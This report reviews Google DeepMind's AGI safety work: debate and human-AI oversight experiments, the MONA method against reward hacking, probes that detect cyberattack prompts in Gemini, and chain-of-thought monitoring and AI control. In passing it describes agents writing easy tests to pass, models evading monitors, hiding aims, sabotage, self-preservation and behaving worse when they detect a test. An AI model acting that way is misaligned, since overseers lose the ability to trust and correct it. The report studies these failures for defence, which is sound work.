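Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy on all types of question. Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy was easy to beat, because the adviser was wrong so often. The comparison between debate and a judge working alone matters more, and its results depended on the type of question. In the reading tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, while in the tasks in the right-hand column, everyone had the same text.

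| Judge | Debate compared with no help, article hidden from judge | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. A result of 0.037 narrowly passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is the only clear success in the right-hand column. That column is also closer to the real problem, because a superhuman AI's advantage over its judges will probably include better reasoning, not just access to text they haven't read. Debate showed no significant benefit on questions with pictures either.

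Debate helped most of the judges when the article was hidden, but they did even better when they could read it. In theory, a good debate should be nearly as useful as the full text, or more useful.

In a variation closer to real use, the AI chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88 per cent of the questions with articles, 84 per cent of the other text questions and 71 per cent of those with pictures. When it argued alone, the judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judges caught many more of its wrong answers, but also rejected somewhat more of its right ones. This is the study's best evidence for debate, since the purpose of oversight is to catch a capable model's mistakes.

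Other findings were less encouraging. Stronger debaters made the judges only slightly more accurate, and Shah and colleagues wrote that this effect must be much larger for debate to succeed in the long run. Three rounds of debate were no better than one. In theory, the back-and-forth allows a judge to settle hard questions, so these models were probably getting little from the part of debate that should matter most.

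Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were quite good but the judges were the weak point. Developers train language models to answer questions, but rarely to assess opposing arguments. Nobody had trained the debaters to win debates either. The team planned to train better judges first and then the debaters, to see whether the results improved.

Their explanation is plausible, and it fits an older suggestion that debate only helps judges who are already above a certain level of ability. But it also makes the theory hard to disprove, because a supporter can blame almost any bad result on the judge. Results from other groups, which Shah and colleagues reviewed in 2025, were mixed:

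- In one study, debate worked when skilled people did the arguing but not when GPT-4 replaced them.
- In another, language models debated computer code in front of people who could not program, and the results were mostly negative.
- A third group trained its debaters by having them argue against each other, and judges became about 4 per cent more accurate.

It is also difficult to design a fair experiment. Hiding an article from the judge does not weaken the judge's reasoning, but people judging a superhuman AI may be outmatched in reasoning too. A weaker model used as the judge may be unable to follow the arguments. Easy tasks do not need debate, and on very hard ones current models may argue too badly for researchers to learn anything. Some outside researchers have started to study the gap in ability between overseers and the AI they oversee. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*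 (2026), which proposes a different method, cites 2025 work by Engels and colleagues on how the chance of successful oversight changes as this gap widens.

### People checking facts with AI help

Another question is what an AI should show human judges. In a promising early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than the assistant did alone or than they did without it.

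Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a task closer to the work of Google's own raters. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users and asked whether each was accurate. Their AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. They also had 475 people check the sentences without AI help.

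The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent. Taking the majority view of several people raised the human figure to 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident (62 per cent or lower), people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using the human verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3 per cent.

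Jain and colleagues then tested ten ways of giving the human checkers help from the AI. Showing them only the search results and quotations it had found worked best. Giving this help on the difficult sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they trusted it too much and accepted its mistakes. This complicates any plan that relies on AI systems explaining themselves to people, and is one reason to have a second AI argue the other side.

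The improvement from 87.7 to 91.3 per cent is real but modest, equal to about 69 more correct sentences out of 1,918. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so it might work less well on new ones. As people got more practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that pointed towards an answer made them less accurate.

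Rishub Jain later moved to Sampura Research and led a larger study there. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks were closer to safety work than fact-checking alone, and included spotting deception by AI systems and unsafe plans by AI agents. The team chose tasks that both people and AI often get wrong.

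Groups of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of the items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78 per cent. Pairing Sonnet with a second AI model instead of people would have helped less, because the two models' errors were more alike.

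Shi and colleagues could not turn much of this potential into better results. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with AI. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The approach that had worked for fact-checking was not reliable on other tasks.

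People with AI help also did worse on the questions that mattered most, those that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone. When one method showed them up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, their accuracy on these questions fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent, though their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent. A method that used Gemini to split the task into smaller parts had a similar effect, because Gemini had usually filled in most of the answers already. People with either kind of help also missed more of the unsafe plans. The comparison does not prove that the help caused all of these changes, but the pattern matches the overtrust in the earlier study.

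Neither method was the evidence-only help that had worked best for Jain and colleagues, so the new study does not refute that result. It shows that average accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight, because a checker who always agrees with the AI will match its score without correcting any of its mistakes.

### MONA: removing the reward for long schemes

Debate and fact-checking aids are meant to help the overseer spot bad behaviour. ASAT has also worked on a training method that gives a model less reason to behave badly in ways the overseer would miss. *MONA* (2025) introduced this method, which is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

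Reward hacking is when an AI earns a high reward in a way its developers did not want, sometimes over several steps. For example, an agent might write tests for a program, then write the program, and get a reward if the program passes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the final reward also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. If easy tests make a pass more likely, the agent will learn to write easy tests, even if nobody notices.

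Under MONA, rewards from later steps do not count towards earlier ones. For each step, the agent gets:

reward for the step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much a step will help with the rest of the task. An agent that writes easy tests is rewarded only for how useful the overseer thought they were when it wrote them, not for the program passing them later. It therefore has no reason to learn a scheme whose benefit comes several steps later, even if the overseer would never have detected the scheme.

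The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose benefits the overseer can recognise in advance, so it can miss good plans. For example, Go experts in charge of the approval would probably have discouraged AlphaGo's Move 37. An overseer with better tools for judging plans would reject fewer good ones, which is a reason to develop MONA and debate together.

MONA also doesn't prevent a simpler kind of cheating, in which the agent is rewarded for a single action that fools the overseer. *MONA* presents this as a worthwhile trade-off because single-step hacks are easier to deal with. That is probably true for most tasks today, but a very capable AI might do a lot in one step, such as writing an entire program with a hidden flaw.

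### How far the work had got by July 2026

Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that most of the amplified oversight team's effort was going into experiments on various forms of debate. They had not yet published that work. In 2024, the team had said it would train judges and then debaters to see whether this fixed the problems in that year's results. As of July 2026, its publications did not show whether training had fixed them.

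The published theory has advanced steadily. Researchers identified obfuscated arguments as a problem in 2020, and by 2025 they had a set of rules that deals with it under stated conditions. There is much less experimental evidence. Google DeepMind has shown that debate helps some weak judges with some questions, and that the right kind of evidence helps people check facts. But it has not published a demonstration that debate serves its purpose, which is to train a capable model to be more honest on questions its judges cannot answer.

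Some difficulties would remain even if the experiments went well. Debate relies on breaking hard questions into easy ones, but people can be consistently wrong about easy questions too. For instance, they may prefer longer answers or ones that agree with their own opinions. An AI may also have good reasons that nobody can put into words, such as a faint pattern across millions of examples. A judge who rewards only what a debater can explain would discourage the AI from using that knowledge.

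The team also says that amplified oversight would not be enough even if it worked perfectly. It can give a model the right feedback on everything it does in training, but two models with different goals can behave identically there. One model's goal might be to do what its users intend, and the other's to do whatever its overseers will approve. Both would get top ratings while someone was checking their work, but they could act very differently if the company later gave them unsupervised access to systems unlike anything in their training.

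Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Better judges cannot rule it out, because the judges made no mistake. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would require other work, such as training on deliberately difficult cases, getting models to recognise when they are uncertain, and monitoring them after release.

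## What has the program finished, dropped and changed?

Shah and colleagues suggested several remedies for goal misgeneralisation in 2024, and one of them, monitoring, had become a large part of ASAT's work by July 2026. Shah and Farquhar do not mention two of the other remedies, difficult training cases and estimates of uncertainty, in their update, so it is unclear whether the team dropped them or never took them up.

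Since the program has no schedule, comparing its 2024 and 2026 updates is the closest outsiders can get to checking its progress.

| What the team reported or planned in 2024 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revise its overall approach to AGI safety | Published as the 2025 plan |
| Work out which safeguards each dangerous capability level calls for | Set out more clearly in the FSF's second version |
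| Find rules for debate that demand less of the honest side | New rules published, with conditions attached |
| Train AI judges, then AI debaters | Debate experiments under way but unpublished |
| Interpretability work focused on sparse autoencoders | Most of the effort moved elsewhere |
| No more investment in the "science of deep learning" | Not mentioned |

This is a respectable record for two years, although the team set its own goals and wrote the account of its own progress. Shah and Farquhar say that ASAT is now "fully in the midgame" and focuses more on getting its work into Google's products.

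The last row of the table shows that the team is willing to stop work that succeeded scientifically. It had studied grokking, in which a neural network suddenly gets much better at new examples long after it has learned its training examples. The team's explanation correctly predicted several effects that nobody had seen before. But the hope that a better understanding of training would make AI safer mostly went unfulfilled, and the team decided that other work was a better use of its time.

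### Giving up on sparse autoencoders

A much larger change came in interpretability. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns, called latents, from a very long list. Researchers hoped each latent would match a recognisable concept, so they could identify which concepts the model was using.

By 2024 the team had designed two improved kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) and released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs covering every layer of two of Google's smaller open models. Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare the SAEs' latents with, so it was hard to tell how well SAEs worked.

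Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, therefore tested SAEs on a practical task: detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including when a jailbreak disguised it. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with a problem as hard as detecting deception, they should already do something useful that simpler methods could not, or at least perform nearly as well as those methods.

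The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capital letters.

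They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new prompts. The SAEs did worse:

- A detector using a single latent could not even fit the training examples.
- With about 20 latents, a detector fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompt.
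- Further training of the SAEs on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.
- A linear probe that read the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one that read the activity itself, so the SAE was throwing away relevant information.

Smith and colleagues had expected the SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

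The test was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited from fixing a flaw in the training data that SAEs had helped the researchers find. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could have told them apart from the harmful ones by looking for question marks. Harmful intent may also be too vague an idea to match a few latents, even in a perfect SAE.

The researchers said this result alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had found that SAEs worked poorly for making models forget information and for steering their behaviour, and most of the successes were in narrow or artificial settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match SAEs at several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. Two of its authors belong to the Google DeepMind team, so the study is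 only partly independent.

Smith and colleagues' test served partly as a deadline because it gave the team a result that would count as failure. When that result came, the team moved most of its people to other work and published its reasons. It continued some work on SAEs and later released Gemma Scope 2, which lets outside researchers use them on a newer family of models.

The team now starts from a practical problem and uses whatever method helps. In one case, researchers investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself and found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour. Shah and Farquhar believe the change of direction significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere. It probably did, given how much the team had put into SAEs, but other groups were publishing negative results at the same time, and those results would have made many researchers doubtful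 anyway.

### Putting probes into Gemini

Smith and colleagues were surprised at how well the linear probe worked, and suggested that companies could use probes as monitors that need little compute. Google has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind them. The probes in that paper look for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks.

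Google could have a second language model read every prompt, but this might double the cost of running Gemini. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activity that Gemini already produces while processing the prompt. If the probe's score passes a set threshold, Google can step in before Gemini answers.

Long prompts made attacks hard to detect. A prompt to Gemini can contain about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attacker can hide one harmful sentence among several folders of ordinary code. A standard linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so the harmful sentence has little effect on the result. Looking only for the most suspicious token catches the attack, but some probes of this kind raised far too many false alarms. For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest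 average.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Newly written disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe (an earlier, more complex design) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Chosen probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

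The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid blocking innocent users.

The type of probe that had been almost perfect in the SAE study missed nearly every attack in long prompts. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show how much work it can take to turn a good research result into a safeguard that a company can use. Training an earlier design on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

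Kramár and colleagues claim at one point that their probes outperform language models. In their main results, though, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall error, and the probe's clear advantage was costing over 10,000 times less. Combining the two gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. In this arrangement, the probe classified the obvious cases and passed about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash.

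Deploying probes in Gemini also required changes to many parts of the systems that run it. Shah and Farquhar say an early start, which they credit to the FSF, was especially useful for this work. The probes are ASAT's clearest example of research reaching a product, and they support the idea that a team without a deadline can still finish projects.

The probes miss many attacks rewritten to avoid detection, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The probes also address misuse by people and do not make Gemini better aligned.

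Part of the project resembled OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research. The team used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves algorithms, to search for better probes. One probe it found had an overall error of 2.5 per cent, about the same as the researchers' own design. People still chose the problem, the starting design and the way to score the results, choices that are closer to the parts of research that Leike expected to be hard to automate.

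### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer. A monitor can read it for signs that a model intends to deceive someone or break a rule. When ASAT began to prioritize this work, about two years before the 2026 update, it mostly heard that chains of thought were too unfaithful to be useful, meaning they often did not show how the model had really reached its answer.

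Shah and Farquhar agree that chains of thought are often unfaithful, but say this mostly happens on easy tasks, which the model could have done without writing anything. On a hard task, the model needs to write out its reasoning, much as a person needs paper for long division. Most of the harmful plans that worry them, such as evading a company's security, would be hard.

The reason, Shah told 80,000 Hours, is that a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers. A later layer can send information back to an earlier one only by writing a token for the model to read, so the model can do only a limited number of consecutive reasoning steps before it has to write something down. ASAT calls this limit opaque serial depth and has proposed using it to measure how much reasoning a model with a new design could do without writing it down.

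This shows that the information must be in the text somewhere, but people also have to be able to understand it. Shah expects them to manage this for some time, because models learn to reason in human language during pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. Later reinforcement learning is much less efficient, and he doubts that it could soon create a new language for reasoning. He admits that nobody can prove this.

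In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, the team tested the first part of the argument. Models had trouble getting past a monitor when they needed to write out their reasoning to do the task. This result supports the argument, but only for the models of the time, and it doesn't show that they were unable to evade the monitor.

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) urged developers to consider how their decisions affect how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. Its 41 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, and included Legg, Dragan and Shah. Sutskever endorsed the paper, according to *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025).

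Crouse also quotes the paper's caveat that it was unclear how much of the success of monitoring came from models needing to reason in writing and how much from their tending to do so. If it is mostly a tendency, further training could remove it without making the models less capable.

Shah and Farquhar say their work helped bring about a "tentative industry consensus" that chains of thought are worth preserving. Some outside evidence supports this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended that developers publish tests of how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss the subject in the reports they issue with new models. He also named Shah as one of three advisers on the 2025 paper. The other two advisers and most of the authors worked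 on the same cause, so ASAT's share of the credit is impossible to measure. The consensus is also only tentative, since companies that agree to consider preserving chains of thought can still decide against it.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether reading a model's chain of thought helps a checker catch violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions for violations. The checker missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not explain why or give the number of records. The two models may also share blind spots because they come from the same family. In other experiments that Exame mentions, reading the reasoning helped.

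ASAT's argument could still hold despite this result, since the evidence may well have been in the text. But a monitor also has to draw the right conclusion from that evidence, and a plausible explanation can lead it to drop a justified suspicion. People in ASAT's own fact-checking study made a similar mistake by trusting the AI's explanations too much.

### How long the reasoning will stay readable

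Shah told 80,000 Hours that his median estimate was that monitoring would stay useful for another four or five years. He had recently asked people at a conference whether it would last even one or two years (he could not remember which), and they were split. His main reason for expecting it to last is economic. The chips that train AI are fast because they do many calculations at once, so a design that needs long chains of hidden steps would be slow to train.

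Some designs pass richer information than a single written word from one step to the next. Shah thinks people could still follow many of these by looking at the few most likely words at each step. They could then delete everything else and check whether the model performed as well as before. If it did, the deleted information probably contained little hidden reasoning. With enough training, though, the same channel might become unreadable.

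OpenAI may already be moving in that direction. Galetti (2026) writes in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* that OpenAI's Astra models loop an intermediate result through the network several times before producing a readable word. This is an opinion column, so it is weak evidence about the design. If he is right, the hidden part of the reasoning has grown longer much sooner than Shah's estimate suggests, though not necessarily long enough to defeat monitoring.

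In their DeepMind Institute essay, Shah and Dragan call for keeping this reasoning readable. Shah and Farquhar say that readable reasoning helps researchers study more powerful systems, investigate incidents, and start developing better monitors. Shah would also support a limit on opaque serial depth, preferably as an industry-wide standard, so that no company has to give up an advantage alone.

In case this fails, ASAT is preparing a fallback called AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Shah gives the example of treating an AI agent working inside Google as a possibly hostile employee. The agent would have its own identity and few permissions, and would have to justify each request for more. If it lied in a request, investigators would have a record of the lie.

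### Deep Alignment and the two ways to read it

ASAT used to avoid the immediate priorities of the Gemini teams because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. With its newer Deep Alignment work, it picks projects that it thinks will carry over to future systems and develops them with those teams. Besides the likeness they see between current models and the ones that will speed up AI research, Shah and Farquhar give two reasons:

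- Early choices may have lasting effects, as they did when models learned to reason in readable language.
- If AI develops very quickly, a Gemini model from the near future may itself do the research that produces its successors, so that model has to be aligned.

The published projects are about the later stages of Gemini's training. One examines how training on example answers affects the model's safety. Another examines why simple filters for bad examples fail, and a third uses artificially written documents to instil good traits.

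On a favourable reading, the team is responding sensibly to short timelines. A method for aligning superintelligence is no use if people rely on misaligned earlier models for research. Leike's plan also began with aligning those earlier models.

Shah, speaking for himself rather than Google, told 80,000 Hours that the team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. He said it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have found every problem that superintelligence might bring, let alone solved them. He also sees little need to prepare for automated alignment research, because an AI that can speed up ordinary AI research should be able to speed up alignment research too, if the company is willing to devote enough compute to it. That condition matters, given what happened to OpenAI's team.

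A less favourable reading is that ASAT has put off the hardest problem, and can keep doing so because it has no deadline for reporting on it. Some of the evidence comes from Shah, who became worried about alignment because people might be unable to follow the arguments or reasoning of superhuman AI. He said that this was "basically not true of current AI systems", and that success with current models is therefore little evidence of how well people will handle the later problems.

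This does not flatly contradict the case for Deep Alignment, which depends on success carrying over to the next important models, not to superintelligence. But it leaves a gap between those models and superintelligence. Debate is the team's main attempt to fill it.

Short timelines strengthen both readings. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects AI progress to become much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also argues that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. If he is right about the pace, work on the next Gemini models is urgent, but AI better than the best humans at almost everything would also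 arrive well within Shah's five years, so the team could no longer put off work on making it safe.

Shah is more doubtful that such an acceleration is close, and on his view the team's order of work is reasonable. The favourable reading better explains ASAT's change of direction, because the team's reasons are specific and it has kept working on debate. The criticism is still a fair account of the risk. ASAT has a test for when to drop a technique that does not work, but it has published no comparable test for when it must return to superintelligence.

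### What the team has not finished

Shah and Farquhar are open about how little they can do to measure alignment itself. They say that projects in this area are usually either important or tractable, but not both. Several pieces of work remain incomplete by the team's own account:

- It has no evaluation that would reliably catch a model hiding its aims, and considers the problem very hard to make progress on.
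- Its honeypots, which use real situations from Gemini's deployment to see whether a model will commit sabotage, might catch an early schemer but probably not a very competent one.
- Monitoring of the AI agents that Google uses internally still needs better quality, coverage and efficiency.
- The team hopes to turn its theoretical work on agents into a general way of learning a system's goals from its behaviour, but has not done so yet.

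A model can give misleading evaluation results even when it is not trying to deceive anyone. In the team's alignment evaluations of Gemini, models sometimes behaved worse when they realised they were being tested, because they took the evaluation for a test of strategy in which ruthless behaviour would score better.

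## Can the safety program hold Google to its plans?

ASAT can find problems in Gemini and design safeguards against them, but other people at Google decide whether to use those safeguards. The first Frontier Safety Framework did not commit those people to anything, as commentators pointed out in 2024 and Shah and colleagues agreed in that year's update. They explained that the science was at an early stage and best practices would need to change, and wrote that what they cared about was "whether the work is actually done."

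Shah and colleagues cited Gemini 1.5 as evidence. The team had tested it for dangerous capabilities and published the results, which it thought were good enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They were also proud of "currently setting the bar on transparency" about such tests, and hoped other laboratories would follow. Outsiders could therefore fairly judge the framework by what Google did with its next models.

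### A policy that promises little

Shah opposes fixed safety commitments in general because researchers keep changing their minds about what works. Critics had called Google's first framework weak and unambitious because it did not contain the word "commit". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah said the framework gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do than the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave of what Anthropic would do. That policy made firm commitments that Anthropic later softened. He also said that Google is "very paranoid" about anything it says it is doing, so he finds its statements easier to trust than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

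He has a point, since a modest policy that a company follows is more useful to outsiders than an ambitious one it abandons. But a company that promises little can keep its word without doing much. Google had also made firmer promises to governments about publishing safety information.

Google has revised the framework three times in just under two years. The April 2026 version added a section on governance, which the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. The reviewer considered the update an improvement overall but thought the framework still relied on Google's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

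Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal body to approve a safety case before broad deployment when a model has reached a critical capability level. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a page from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes this rule more strictly, as applying to every model. The people who give that approval work for Google, and Google can rewrite the rule.

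### Who can stop a release

The question 80,000 Hours' audience most often submitted before the interview was whether Shah's team has a hard veto over training or deploying a future AGI. Shah answered that the team's role is advisory. If Sundar Pichai disagrees with its recommendation, Pichai makes the final decision.

Shah disliked the question because it assumes the safety team and the company are adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. If he thinks something is wrong with a model, he takes it to Anca Dragan, his manager. If she agrees, she takes it one level higher and recommends against the launch.

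Dragan started as head of safety and by December 2025 was also co-leading Gemini's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves. The second role probably gives her objections more weight with senior managers than those of someone who only runs a research group. It also makes her partly responsible for getting the model finished, although she is the person who has to pass on Shah's objection.

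Before each launch, staff test the model for present-day harms, such as whether it will help someone write a suicide note or incite violence. "If the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model," Shah said. These tests do constrain the company, but Google would have strong reasons to avoid these harms even without an AGI safety team.

For the severe risks ASAT was set up to study, Shah does not think capability tests need to happen before every release. Companies want to launch a finished model as soon as they can, so any test that holds up the launch has to be quick, which may make it worse. He would rather test an earlier model, or the same model a month before release, and leave a safety buffer below the dangerous level. He also thinks a misaligned model could more easily cause trouble inside the company, where it has more permissions, and that a test before public release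 comes too late to prevent this.

This is a sensible way to run tests if capabilities grow smoothly, but people outside Google lose their most obvious chance to see a safety team hold up a release. They have to rely on Google to publish the earlier results and explain how much of the buffer is left.

### Too little support, or too many constraints?

One reader welcomed the 2025 plan but argued in an online comment that Google DeepMind needed better plans less than it needed its leaders to agree to "moderately costly things". The reader later added that the same was true of Anthropic. When someone asked what the safety team should do differently, the reader replied "maybe nothing". Another commenter suggested looking for work that makes models both safer and more capable, since companies are much more likely to adopt it.

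Shah described a different obstacle. Google has to produce a single set of model weights, run on a single system, that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, behaving safely, speaking many languages and answering quickly. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly harm the model's performance on other requirements, so Google DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time, even though many would help.

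Filters outside the model are easier to change, and staff can aim them at particular prompts or problems. But Shah admitted that filters cannot solve everything, and that this limits how quickly the company can respond to a new safety concern.

He does not think his employer is indifferent, since DeepMind was voluntarily funding an AGI safety team well before he joined. But he advises outsiders to treat AI companies as if they were apathetic, because everyone there is busy and has many other requirements to meet. Anyone proposing a safety measure should explain exactly what the company needs to do and why this will not harm anything else it cares about.

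The two accounts are compatible, and for most safeguards they lead to the same prediction, that Google will adopt cheap measures that don't interfere with Gemini and be slow to adopt expensive or disruptive ones. The probes that detect cyberattacks fit this well because they take almost no compute to run. They are also some evidence against the complaint about leadership, since somebody had to approve the changes to many parts of Google's systems that were needed to put them into Gemini.

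Limited hiring is harder to explain by technical constraints. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin says the team's main difficulty had shifted from working out what to do to getting obvious improvements into a complicated product, so it needed more software engineers. He also says Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. If a shortage of people who can implement safeguards is slowing the work, the company's leaders could hire more of them.

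Shah also said that Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds. With perhaps one exception, they all named an advance in AI capabilities, such as the release of GPT-4. If executives respond the same way, the safety team will find it easiest to get expensive measures approved once models are already very capable, which may leave little time to build them.

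The two explanations lead to different predictions when a decision has no effect on the model itself. Publishing a document on time or keeping a promise about weapons does not make Gemini slower or worse at languages.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for every major public release more powerful than the best existing models.

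Three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page card that one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the public first got access to the model.

At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of a "troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The activist group PauseAI organised the letter. According to the post *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, PauseAI's members had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign, and the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron.

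The lawmakers based their complaint on another set of promises, which Google signed at a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. It had agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government safety institutes had taken part in the testing. The lawmakers objected that the short card had no real detail about outside evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. They wanted Google to do three things:

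- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model;
- publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable for every future release;
- name the outside testers and give the dates of their work.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as a release. Google called the March version a preview and said in May that the detailed report would come once the final version was fully available. But people could already use the preview, so any harm the model could do to the public was already possible.

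Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including those from the summit. It said the AI Security Institute and other outside testers check its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This answered the question the lawmakers said Google had refused to address, but only after they had raised it publicly.

Nothing here suggests that Google skipped the tests, and it may well have done the work by the standard that Shah and colleagues set in 2024. But outsiders couldn't tell in April 2025, even though ASAT had been proud of its openness about testing less than a year earlier. The episode also weakens Shah's argument that Google's caution makes its statements easier to trust, because Google chose to make these promises and kept them late at best.

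Other companies did much the same that spring. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Competition is therefore a more likely explanation than anything specific to Google, but having a permanent safety program did not protect Google from competitive pressure.

### What later models received

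Google's reporting has improved a good deal since then, though not for every model.

| Model | Safety information published |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six-page model card three weeks after release; longer report in late June 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Separate report on the Frontier Safety Framework, November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card with a result for the cyber alert threshold |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14-page model card and 217-page safety and security report, October 2026 |

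Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) was the kind of document that had been missing in the spring. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and included an exploratory approach to misalignment. Shah and Farquhar describe it as joint work between ASAT and many partner teams. ASAT contributed its tests of whether a model can act stealthily and understand its own situation, and its research on how readable the model's reasoning is.

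Google did not make this standard for every later model. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, where the company collects its full safety reports, still listed only the one for Gemini 3 Pro, although Google had also released Gemini 3.1 Pro by then. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google disclosed in the newer model's card that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical capability level above it.

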